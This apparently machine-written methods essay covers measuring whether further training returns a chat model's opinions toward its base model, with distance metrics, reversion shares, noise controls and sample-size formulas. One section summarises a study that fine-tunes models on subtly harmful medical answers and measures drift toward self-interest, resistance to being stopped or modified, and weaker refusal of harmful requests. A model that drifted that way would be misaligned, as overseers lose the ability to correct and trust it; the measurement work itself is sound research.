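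The solution is to write a document that would naturally continue with an answer, such as an interview transcript that stops just before the participant's reply. Haller and colleagues used a partly completed questionnaire. Each prompt gave one Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 political questions, followed by a new question for the model to answer. They repeated this with other members' answers and averaged the results, because 60 conservative answers in the prompt make the model more likely to give another conservative answer.

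This made answers less sensitive to wording, but it failed for one model. The base version of OLMo, an earlier member of the Olmo family, answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, which covered seven questions and many politicians. Taken literally, those answers reject both the free market and the redistribution of wealth. The model no longer always answered "no" when the prompt contained fewer sample answers, so the cause was probably the long prompt rather than a political position.

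The two Llama base models did give both answers, but their results were not very informative. The smaller model's probability of "yes" differed from the actual share of "yes" among politicians by 12.8 points on average, and the larger model's by 9.2. A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 50% would have been off by 11.6 points. A base model's answers can be stable simply because they barely depend on the question.

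The sample answers also influence the model's opinions. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the results were about as stable, but in some cases the model leaned the other way. The last sample answer had an especially strong effect. If the reference distribution comes from a human population, putting that population's answers in the prompt may also pull every checkpoint toward that distribution.

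A chat model normally receives a question between special markers that separate the user's text from the model's, and a base model may never have seen these markers. If the base model gets a questionnaire and the chat model gets a normal chat message, part of the difference between their answers comes from the prompt format. Giving the chat model the question in both formats shows how large that part is.

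Using only one wording can also create a gap. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed survey questions in ways known to sway people, such as beginning with "Wouldn't you agree", and in ways that don't, such as adding typos. Llama 2 base models reacted more to the leading wordings than their chat versions did, and usually less to the typos.

### Neutral answers and refusals

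Survey respondents rarely refuse to answer, but some chat models often do. The smallest Llama 2 chat model that Wang and colleagues tested refused about half of the Pew questions. Other responses take no side, ask for more information or present both positions. Whether researchers count these responses can change the result.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their stance on 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. They asked about each post in five differently worded multiple-choice prompts, such as whether the model agreed with the post or supported it. The options were support, oppose, neutral and not sure. They then compared three base models with their chat versions. In the table, "agreement" means that a model gave matching answers to the different wordings, not that it agreed with the politician.

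| Model | Version | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Base | 60.8% | 67.8% | 3.1% |
| | Chat | 49.5% | 68.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 56.9% | 70.1% | 0% |
| | Chat | 61.7% | 73.9% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 56.5% | 63.0% | 5.1% |
| | Chat | 54.2% | 70.3% | 16.2% |

Post-training seems to have made Gemma much less consistent when all answers are counted, but it made almost no difference when neutral and unsure answers are excluded. The chat model often took a side under one wording and stayed neutral under another, but it was no more likely than the base model to switch between support and opposition. Qwen's consistency fell slightly after post-training when all answers are counted, but clearly rose when neutral and unsure answers are excluded.

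Reversion is open to the same ambiguity. This invented example uses the same measure of the gap as the death penalty table.

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Gap to base model, all answers | Gap to base model, neutral removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat model | 30 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 28 |
| After further training | 54 | 18 | 28 | 32 | 28 |

Further training closed more than 40% of the gap if neutral answers are counted, but left it unchanged if they are excluded, because three-quarters of the answers that take a side are supportive both before and after. The training made the model more willing to take a side without changing the split between sides. Reporting only one of these results would leave out something important. Excluding neutral answers is also risky when there are many. If 95 of 100 answers are neutral, the other five determine the whole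 distribution.

The answer format affects how often a model abstains, but not always in the same direction. In a test on gender stereotypes, Merzlyakova and colleagues found that models abstained more in free text, and Mistral's model went from the most biased of the three to the least. Osman and colleagues examined 30 cases in which their methods disagreed and found five refusals, all in response to multiple-choice prompts. Their free-text prompts asked for a short reply expressing the model's own view, which may have discouraged refusals.

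Free text also contains many weak stances that don't fit any of the four labels. In the same 30 cases, Osman and colleagues found 22 responses that agreed or disagreed only indirectly or with qualifications. A judge could reasonably label many of these neutral.

A person who skips a Pew question may have no opinion or may not want to share one, while a chat model may refuse because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Matching the public's refusal rate is therefore not evidence that a model matches the public's opinions. Researchers should count explicit refusals separately from neutral answers and requests for more context.

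### A recommended protocol

No single procedure is reliable enough to show that a model's opinions have reverted. The following protocol uses each procedure for what it measures best and applies to the base model, the original chat model and the further-trained model.

1. **Fix the prompts in advance.** Give all three checkpoints the same plain-text prompts, written so that a base model will answer them. Give the two chat models the normal chat format as well, and report those results separately.
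2. **Randomize the order of the options.** Four options have 24 possible orders, which is few enough to use all of them. For longer lists, use a random sample of orders. Report the A-bias of each checkpoint, and check whether the base model's averaged answers differ from an even split.
3. **Use several wordings.** Five is a reasonable minimum. Average the results within each question, and report how much they vary.
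4. **Collect both forced and free answers.** Forced answers are easier to compare across checkpoints, while free answers show what users would see. Do not average the two. If only one of them moves toward the base model, report that.
5. **Fix the temperature and report it.** A value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Report any other sampling settings and the number of answers per question too.
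6. **Report neutral answers separately.** Give the rates of neutral answers, unsure answers and refusals for each checkpoint, then calculate the gap to the reference both with and without them.
7. **Ask for a stated distribution as a check.** Name the population in the prompt. If the sampled answers have spread out but the stated distribution has not moved, the training may have changed how the model samples and not what it represents about people's opinions.

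## Computing the distance and the share of reversion

After a base model, a chat model and a further-trained model have answered the same questions, a researcher has three opinion distributions per question and needs to measure the distance between any two of them. There are several standard distance measures, and the choice among them can change which model appears to have reverted most.

In the invented example below, a question has four ordered answers, from "strongly agree" (answer 1) to "strongly disagree" (answer 4). The base model's answers are spread fairly evenly, and post-training has concentrated them on "somewhat agree". X, Y and Z are three possible results of further training.

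| | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Chat model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| X | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

On every answer, X has moved between half and two-thirds of the way back to the base model. Y answers at random. Z's answers are as concentrated as the chat model's, but they are concentrated on "somewhat disagree".

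### Four distances

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between two distributions *P* and *Q*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|.

This is the gap in the earlier death penalty table, the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other. Between the chat model and the base model it is ½ (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.50. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the answers. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, everyone surveyed answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" are then both at a distance of 1 from the public, even though "a fair amount" is closer to the public's answer.

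The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

*Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) informally describes KL divergence as the information lost when *Q* stands in for *P*. It also ignores the order of the answers, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. With natural logarithms, it is 0.55 with the chat model as *P* and the base model as *Q*, and 0.64 the other way round. It is infinite if any answer has zero probability under *Q* but not under *P*. That makes KL a poor choice for sampled answers, since a chat model may give the same answer 50 times out of 50. It works better with letter probabilities, which are rarely exactly zero. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it that way for their census questions, most of which have answers with no natural order.

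The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = ½ (*P* + *Q*):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)).

The distance is always finite, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) points out, because *M* assigns some probability to every answer that has any in either distribution. It is also the same in both directions. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, and the chat model in the example is 0.45 from the base model. Durmus and colleagues subtract this distance from 1 and average over questions to score how similar a model's answers are to a country's.

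Some studies report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which leaves out the square root. The root is important for measuring reversion because it makes the measure a true distance, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If a model's gap to the base model has shrunk by 0.2, the model must therefore have moved by at least 0.2. The divergence doesn't guarantee this. It also grows roughly with the square of small differences, so it exaggerates partial returns. For example, X has closed 60% of its gap to the base model as measured by the distance, but 84% as measured by the divergence.

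Neither version uses the order of the answers, and nor does the Hellinger distance, which Shankar and colleagues report alongside the divergence. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats probability as earth to be shoveled from one answer to another, and counts the amount moved times the number of steps. For equally spaced answers numbered 1 to *N*, it is

W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |F*ₚ*(*k*) − F*_q*(*k*)|, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1,

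where F(*k*) is the total probability of answers 1 to *k*. Between the chat model and the base model, this gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.60. The model that always says "a fair amount" is now 1 step from the public, and the model that always says "not at all" is 3 steps away.

The weakness of this distance is that it assumes answers are evenly spaced. Moving from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" counts the same as moving from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree", even though only the first move changes sides. When the answers have no order, such as a list of political parties, the result depends on how they happen to be numbered. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest. The two are identical on yes-or-no questions.

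Santurkar and colleagues turn the Wasserstein distance into the OpinionQA alignment score:

A(*P*, *Q*) = average over questions of 1 − W(*P*, *Q*)/(*N* − 1).

Dividing the distance by *N* − 1, its largest possible value, puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1. The method excludes refusals and compares them separately. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither" or "about the same", it is placed at the average of the other answers' positions. The chat model's alignment with the base model is 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80, even though half the answers would have to change for the two models to match, and equal odds score 0.92. Small differences in this score can therefore reflect large differences in opinion.

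### The reversion share

None of these distances says how much of the effect of post-training has disappeared. For that, the gap that remains has to be compared with the original one:

reversion share = 1 − *d*(new, reference)/*d*(chat, reference).

Here *d* is any of the distances above, "new" is the further-trained model, and the reference is usually the base model. A share of 1 means a complete return, 0 means the gap is unchanged, and a negative value means the model has moved further away. The reversion share is a ratio built here from standard distances, not an established metric, so it has no accepted threshold for a large value.

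*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a model predicts people's answers in simulated surveys as 100 × (1 − TV(people, model)/TV(people, equal odds)). This score has the same form as the share of reversion, but its starting point is equal odds instead of an earlier version of the model.

| | Chat model | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance to base | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
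| Reversion share | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance to base | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Reversion share | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Wasserstein distance to base | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Reversion share | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.33 |

Y, the model that answers at random, has reverted most by total variation. This is the flattening problem from the death penalty example, and it is worse here because the base model's answers are spread almost evenly. Y does worse by Wasserstein distance because it puts too much probability on "strongly disagree", at the far end of the scale, but it still ties with X. Z has moved away by all three distances.

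The share shows only how much closer a model has come, not how it got there.

### Measuring the direction of movement

An alternative is to ask how far the model has traveled along the straight line from the chat model to the base model. Write *cᵢ*, *rᵢ* and *nᵢ* for the probabilities that the chat model, the reference and the new model give to answer *i*. The projection is

*t* = Σ (*nᵢ* − *cᵢ*)(*rᵢ* − *cᵢ*) / Σ (*rᵢ* − *cᵢ*)².

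*t* is 0 for a model that hasn't moved and 1 for a model that has reached the base model. For X, *t* is 0.2075 / 0.345, or 0.60. It is 1.07 for Y and 1.32 for Z.

Taken alone, the figure for Z would be absurd, since it would mean that a model whose answers are now concentrated on "somewhat disagree" has gone past a full return to the base model. Moving from the chat model to the base model mostly means lowering the probability of "somewhat agree". Z gives that answer even less probability than the base model does, so *t* is high, even though the removed probability has not gone where the base model puts it.

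The missing information is the sideways remainder, the part of the movement that doesn't lie along the line. As a fraction of the chat-to-base distance, it is

*s* = √[Σ (*nᵢ* − *cᵢ* − *t*(*rᵢ* − *cᵢ*))² / Σ (*rᵢ* − *cᵢ*)²].

The value of *s* is 0.02 for X, 0.20 for Y and 1.05 for Z. So X has moved almost straight back, while Z is farther from the line than the chat model is from the base model. A return is complete only when *t* is 1 and *s* is 0.

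The projection separates undoing post-training from learning something new, which the reversion share mixes together. A model that has gone halfway back and also picked up an unrelated opinion can have a share near zero, but its *t* will still be about 0.5. However, the projection ignores the order of the answers, so on ordered questions it should only supplement a Wasserstein distance.

### Controls for flattening

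Y's results are still a problem even with the projection, because a *t* of 1.07 and a remainder of 0.20 could be mistaken for a slightly inaccurate return. Several controls help distinguish a return from an increase in randomness.

| | Base model | Chat model | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (1 = equal odds) | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Reversion share with shuffled labels | | | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
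| Mean answer, from 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.57 |

Entropy, H(*P*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the answers. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of answers gives a score of 1 when all answers are equally likely. Z has exactly the same entropy as the chat model, so its movement can't be flattening. X and Y both have more entropy than the chat model, but either a return or flattening would raise entropy here, so entropy alone can't show which one occurred.

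The uniform baseline is the reversion share that a uniform distribution would receive. On this question it equals Y's share, 0.80 by total variation, which is higher than X's 0.60. A partly flattened distribution is a fairer comparison for X. Averaging the chat model's answer distribution with the uniform distribution gives (0.15, 0.525, 0.175, 0.15), which is about as spread out as X. This mixture has a share of 0.55 by total variation, only slightly below X's, and 0.625 by Wasserstein distance, above X's 0.58.

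So this question provides almost no evidence that X has reverted, because the base model has no clear lean to return to. This is true even though X moved toward the base model on every answer. By contrast, the base model put half of its probability on "strongly oppose" in the earlier death penalty question. A model with equal odds on every answer would have a share of reversion of 0.55 there, compared with 0.89 for the model that moved back toward the base model. Researchers should compute this uniform baseline for each question before training, and give most weight to the questions where it is low.

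Assigning equal odds to every answer can also be hard to beat when the reference is a human population. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, and ten predicted people's answers worse than equal odds did. The best model closed about 41% of the gap between equal odds and the real answers. The researchers read letter probabilities from base models but asked chat models to state a distribution, so the scores don't show whether post-training brings a model closer to people.

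The same baseline explains why models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' tests seemed closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread across the options. Among political groups, for example, moderates had the most evenly spread answers, so a model that drifts toward moderates may only be drifting toward randomness.

Shuffling the answer labels tests whether it matters which answer received which probability. The researcher keeps a model's four probabilities but assigns them to the answers in a different order, then recomputes the distance. Entropy stays the same, so any closeness that remains is due to the spread alone. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, X's share falls from 0.60 to 0.45, while Y's stays at 0.80 because its four probabilities are equal. Sorensen and colleagues applied this control to models and human populations, and the shuffled distributions were generally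 further from people's answers than the unshuffled ones. Shuffling is a harsh test on an ordered scale because it can put high probability at both ends and little in the middle, a pattern that no sensible respondent pool would have.

For ordered questions, the mean and the spread show more clearly how two distributions differ. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, report three numbers for each comparison: the difference in means, the difference in standard deviations, and the normalized Wasserstein distance, which the first two help explain. In the example, X has recovered half of the small change in the mean and almost two-thirds of the lost spread. Y has slightly too much spread, and its mean has overshot the base model's. Z has recovered none of the lost spread, and its mean is six times as far from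 the base model's as the chat model's was.

Gong and colleagues' results also show why to keep the sign of the difference in spread. They compared GPT-4o-mini with US survey respondents on 84 political questions, for 20 demographic groups. When the model answered repeatedly as an individual, the standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.42 lower than that of people's answers. When it stated the whole distribution at once, the standard deviation was 0.04 higher. A distance would be positive in both cases, so it would not show that the spread was too small in one and too large in the other.

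The mean should never be the only statistic compared. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles under different conditions. Some models that matched people's average purchases well were still further from the human distribution than a crude baseline that used the pooled distribution of all human answers for every condition. For the number of packs bought, no model beat that baseline. Even the mean and standard deviation together can miss differences between distributions. On a four-point scale, answers split 33%, 1%, 49% and 17% have the same mean and standard deviation as answers split evenly.

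Moon and colleagues' baseline also applies to measuring reversion. A researcher can average the base model's answers across all questions with the same scale and use that average as the prediction for each question. If a further-trained model is no closer to the base model's answers than this prediction is, it may have picked up the base model's general response tendencies, such as a preference for mild agreement, without recovering the base model's opinions on any particular subject.

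*RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, adds a check on the ranking of the answers, including whether the top answer is the same. The check is easy to explain to nonspecialists but too coarse to use alone. For example, X still has the same top answer as the chat model, and the base model's top two answers are tied.

### Averaging over questions

Researchers can learn little about a model from a single question, so they need an average over many. Before computing distances, they should average each model's probabilities over the wordings and option orders of each question. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 90% probability under one wording and 10% under another, while the reference is an even split. The averaged answers match the reference exactly, but the average of the two distances is 0.40. Sorensen and colleagues averaged over five prompts before comparing models with people.

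Each Wasserstein distance should also be divided by *N* − 1, as in the OpinionQA score. Otherwise, a ten-point question can contribute up to 9 and a yes-or-no question at most 1, so the long scales could dominate.

Averaging reversion shares directly is a mistake, because post-training leaves some answers almost unchanged. The share for such a question has a tiny denominator.

| | Chat to base | New to base | Reversion share |
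|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Question 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Question 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −3.00 |
| Average of the shares | | | −0.63 |
| Share computed from the totals | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The model has closed about half the gap on the two questions that post-training affected and has barely moved on the third. Yet averaging the three shares makes it look as if the model has moved strongly away from the base model. If the chat model and the base model agreed exactly on a question, the share for that question would be undefined. Summing the distances across questions before dividing avoids both problems.

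Hu and colleagues had the same problem because their score is undefined when people split evenly on a question. They replaced each question's denominator with the average denominator for its dataset. Averaging the resulting scores within a dataset is equivalent to dividing the average distances, so their solution is the same as the one in the table. The projection can be totaled in the same way, by summing the numerators and denominators separately over all questions before dividing.

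A share computed from totals gives more weight to the questions where post-training changed the model's answers most, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure how much of that change remains. But it can hide movements in opposite directions. If a model moves back toward its base model on economic questions and equally far away from it on immigration, the overall share is zero. Researchers should report the share for each topic, the number of questions that moved in each direction, and a confidence interval.

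### Opinions that go together

The measures so far compare the distribution of answers to one question at a time. A model can match all of these marginal distributions while getting the relations between opinions wrong.

Suppose that half of a population supports both higher taxes and stricter gun laws, and the other half supports neither. A model that supports each policy half of the time, independently, matches both marginal distributions exactly. But half of its simulated people support only one of the policies, which nobody in the population does. The total variation distance between the joint distributions over the four combinations of answers is 0.50.

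Most studies can't detect this failure because they ask each question in a separate conversation. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that this amounts to pairing the answers to different questions at random. They had six models fill in surveys of 100 questions as particular Americans, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers included in each prompt. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. To keep outliers from deciding the result, they took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbors. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample would.

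| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Correct marginals, answers drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Correct marginals and correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a procedure that drew each answer independently at random from the real totals. This comparison favors the statistical procedures, which had access to the real answers. But the models still did worse after their marginals were corrected, which only lowered their ratios on the World Values Survey to between 1.13 and 1.15. With more reasoning, a fuller record of earlier answers or a larger model, some matched or beat the independent draws, but none did as well as the procedure that included correlations.

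Better marginals can even come with worse correlations. Williams and colleagues tried to make a small model, Phi-3, answer like each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, either by prompting it with a description of the group or by fine-tuning it on Reddit posts by the group's members. Fine-tuning brought the marginals closer to the group's real answers in eight of the ten cases. They then computed how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the groups, and checked whether the models showed the same pattern as people. The agreement was 0.09 for fine-tuning and 0.16 for prompting, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. Both results are poor, and their distance from the human figure matters more than the difference between them.

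The same gap appears outside opinion surveys. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) had models take part in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes. The models were fairly good at reproducing how often people chose each attribute, but they did not consistently reproduce how people combined attributes.

A high share of reversion on the marginals therefore doesn't establish that a model has recovered the base model's patterns of opinion. Testing this requires each checkpoint to complete the whole questionnaire many times, with its earlier answers in the prompt. But if a chat model always gives the same answer to a question, the researcher can't measure that question's correlation with any other. They can still compare complete sets of answers, as Kumagae and Kaneko do, but can't tell whether later training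 has restored a correlation or created a new one.

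## Separating real drift from noise

A reversion share of 0.48 may mean that further training has undone about half of what post-training did, or it may be partly chance. A chat model gives different answers when asked the same question twice, a judge mislabels some of them, and rewording the questions would change the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to measure these errors. The paper is about safety, for example whether fine-tuning makes a model more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests, but most of the procedure also works for opinions.

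Kaplan tested two small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Two of the three prompt sets had 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. One covered self-interest, such as whether the model turns down resources that its task doesn't need, and the other covered whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third set had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Every version of a model answered each prompt twice, and a separate model classified the answers. Drift is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers classified as aligned.

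For opinions, the equivalent is the share of answers that take one side, such as supporting more government spending, averaged over a set of questions.

### The null test

The first check compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. The true difference between them is zero, even if the judge is biased, because the bias affects both samples equally. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions of the models. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

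The test needs to change when the measure is a distance, because distances are never negative, so sampling errors don't cancel out when averaged. Suppose a model is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a researcher draws 50 answers twice. The two shares of "yes" answers will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, so the model will appear to be 0.08 away from itself in total variation. Drawing more answers per question reduces this error, to below 0.02 with 1,000 answers in each draw, but adding more questions doesn't.

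The error also distorts the reversion share. If the chat model started 0.40 from an evenly split base model and has fully returned to it, the measured gap would still be about 0.08 with 50 answers per model, and the share would be 0.80 instead of 1. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of randomness in language models, corrects for this by pooling the two sets of answers, splitting the pool at random 999 times and subtracting the average distance between the halves. This correction is too large when the two distributions are far apart, so drawing more answers is safer.

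Human reference data is noisy too. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split survey respondents into random halves and found a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 between the halves' answers on a scale measuring belief in a just world. Simulated answers were 0.19 from the human ones on average, across many model settings. Without a baseline such as the distance between the human halves, a researcher can't tell whether 0.19 is large.

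Letter probabilities involve no sampling, so reading them twice on one machine is a weak test for noise. A more useful null test is to run the same checkpoint on different servers. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so all checkpoints should run on the same server.

### Known doses

A measure that correctly shows no drift when nothing has changed might still miss real drift. To test this, Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%, while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. On Llama, the aligned share for self-interest fell by 19 points when 75% of the answers were harmful, 27 points at 90% and 31 points at 100%.

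Kaplan compared these changes with the version trained only on correct advice, rather than with the original model, because fine-tuning has side effects regardless of the data. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

A researcher could build a dose series for reversion by fine-tuning a chat model on its own answers to several thousand opinion questions, then repeating the fine-tuning with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of those answers replaced by the base model's. The test must use different questions. If the reversion share doesn't rise with the percentage replaced, the measure isn't working. A second series, with randomly chosen answers as the replacements, would show how much of the rise could come from flattening. Liu and colleagues trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers,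 and these copies already form a dose series for partisan opinion.

A dose describes the training data, so a 50% dose doesn't necessarily produce a reversion share of 0.5. A single fine-tuning run can't show how much the result depends on the random seed. Kaplan repeated three of the runs with new seeds, and the behavioral results agreed within their confidence intervals.

### Comparing the same questions

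Support for a policy might be 90% on one question and 10% on another, and this variation can hide a real shift if the checkpoints answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the researcher can subtract one checkpoint's result from the other's on each question, which cancels most of the variation. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for a significant result without this pairing, by 8 points with it, and by only 2 to 4 points when the researcher also averages repeated answers (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

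Paraphrases need different treatment because answers to six versions of one question tend to agree, so they contain less information than answers to six separate questions. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions. A program draws 30 questions at random, with replacement, from the 30 in a battery, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each question's paraphrases together, recalculates the drift and repeats the process 10,000 times. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

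Correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, so treating every reply as independent would have made some of Kaplan's intervals much too narrow. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found standard errors up to three times larger after accounting for groups of related questions in a reading test. Opinion surveys also often ask several questions in a row about one subject, so a researcher should resample each such series as a unit.

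### Errors from the judge and the wording

Kaplan found that the classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much different judges disagree, whereas Kaplan measured how consistently one judge repeats itself, so their findings only seem to conflict. In a safety benchmark scored by three judges, Messing found that differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular items for another 17%. If one judge is always harsher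 than another, that difference cancels when the same judge scores both checkpoints.

Judge error doesn't cancel out between checkpoints if the judge makes more errors on one of them, for example because that checkpoint hedges more. Kaplan's classifier had to assign a category even to replies that took no position, and when Kaplan set those replies aside, three marginal results were no longer significant. I would use two judges from different developers and have people label a sample of answers from each checkpoint.

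Wording can change both the size and the direction of a result. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. The models' positions differed between languages, but paraphrasing the statements changed the size of some differences and reversed others. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), however, found that smaller models sometimes switched sides on a motion when the prompt was reworded but kept the same overall political pattern.

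In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features for each model. They then separated the variance in a model's answers to a fixed prompt from the variance between prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompts reduces the error from the first source, but only adding prompts reduces the error from the second. If four wordings show movement toward the base model and two show movement away, the average is weak evidence of reversion.

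### How many questions a five-point change requires

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. The table gives it in percentage points for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
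| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% dose against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time on self-interest, so its answers varied little and small changes stood out. Similarly, a change is easier to detect in a chat model that nearly always gives the same opinion than in one whose answers are split.

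Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / δ².

Here δ is the change to detect and *K* is the number of answers each checkpoint gives to each question. ω² is the variance of the true change across questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of single answers to the same question from checkpoints A and B. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, *z*₁ is 1.96, *z*₂ is 0.84 and the first factor is about 7.85.

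Suppose average support across a battery rises from 40% to 45%, so δ = 0.05. Suppose also that the true change has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, so ω² = 0.0225, and that σ² = 0.20 for both checkpoints.

| Answers per question from each checkpoint | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,327 |
| 10 | 197 |
| 50 | 96 |
| Letter probabilities, no sampling | 71 |

Fewer than 71 questions is too few, however many answers each one gets, because the change itself varies from question to question. Paraphrases count only as extra answers to the same question. If related questions triple the variance, as paraphrases did in Kaplan's noisiest comparison, the number of questions needed rises from 96 to about 290.

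Detecting the same rise on a single question would take about 1,530 answers from each checkpoint, and the result would apply only to that question.

### When nothing is detected

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. For each null result, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning on, the drift at a 75% dose was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the drift was −2.2 points, with an interval from −8.6 to 4.2. Neither result is significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a change of 5 points.

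How much a bound on reversion rules out depends on how far post-training moved opinions in the first place. If post-training moved average support by 40 points, a bound of 5 points rules out a return of more than an eighth of that distance, but if it moved support by only 10 points, the same bound allows a return of up to half. Before measuring, researchers should decide how large a return would matter. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but had not fixed it as the bound in advance.

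### Testing many topics

If nothing has changed and a researcher tests each of OpinionQA's 23 topics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 69%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.2% for each topic. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), for example, reasoning seemed to bring five models closer together on 21 disputed moral scenarios (*p* = 0.026), but the result was no longer significant after correction for the other tests in the study.

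With the correction, detecting the same change in each topic takes nearly twice as many questions. OpinionQA has about 65 questions per topic if they are evenly spread, and with 50 answers to each, the correction raises the smallest detectable change from 6.1 to 8.5 points. If the aim is only to find topics worth a closer look, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict option that limits the expected share of false positives among the topics it flags.

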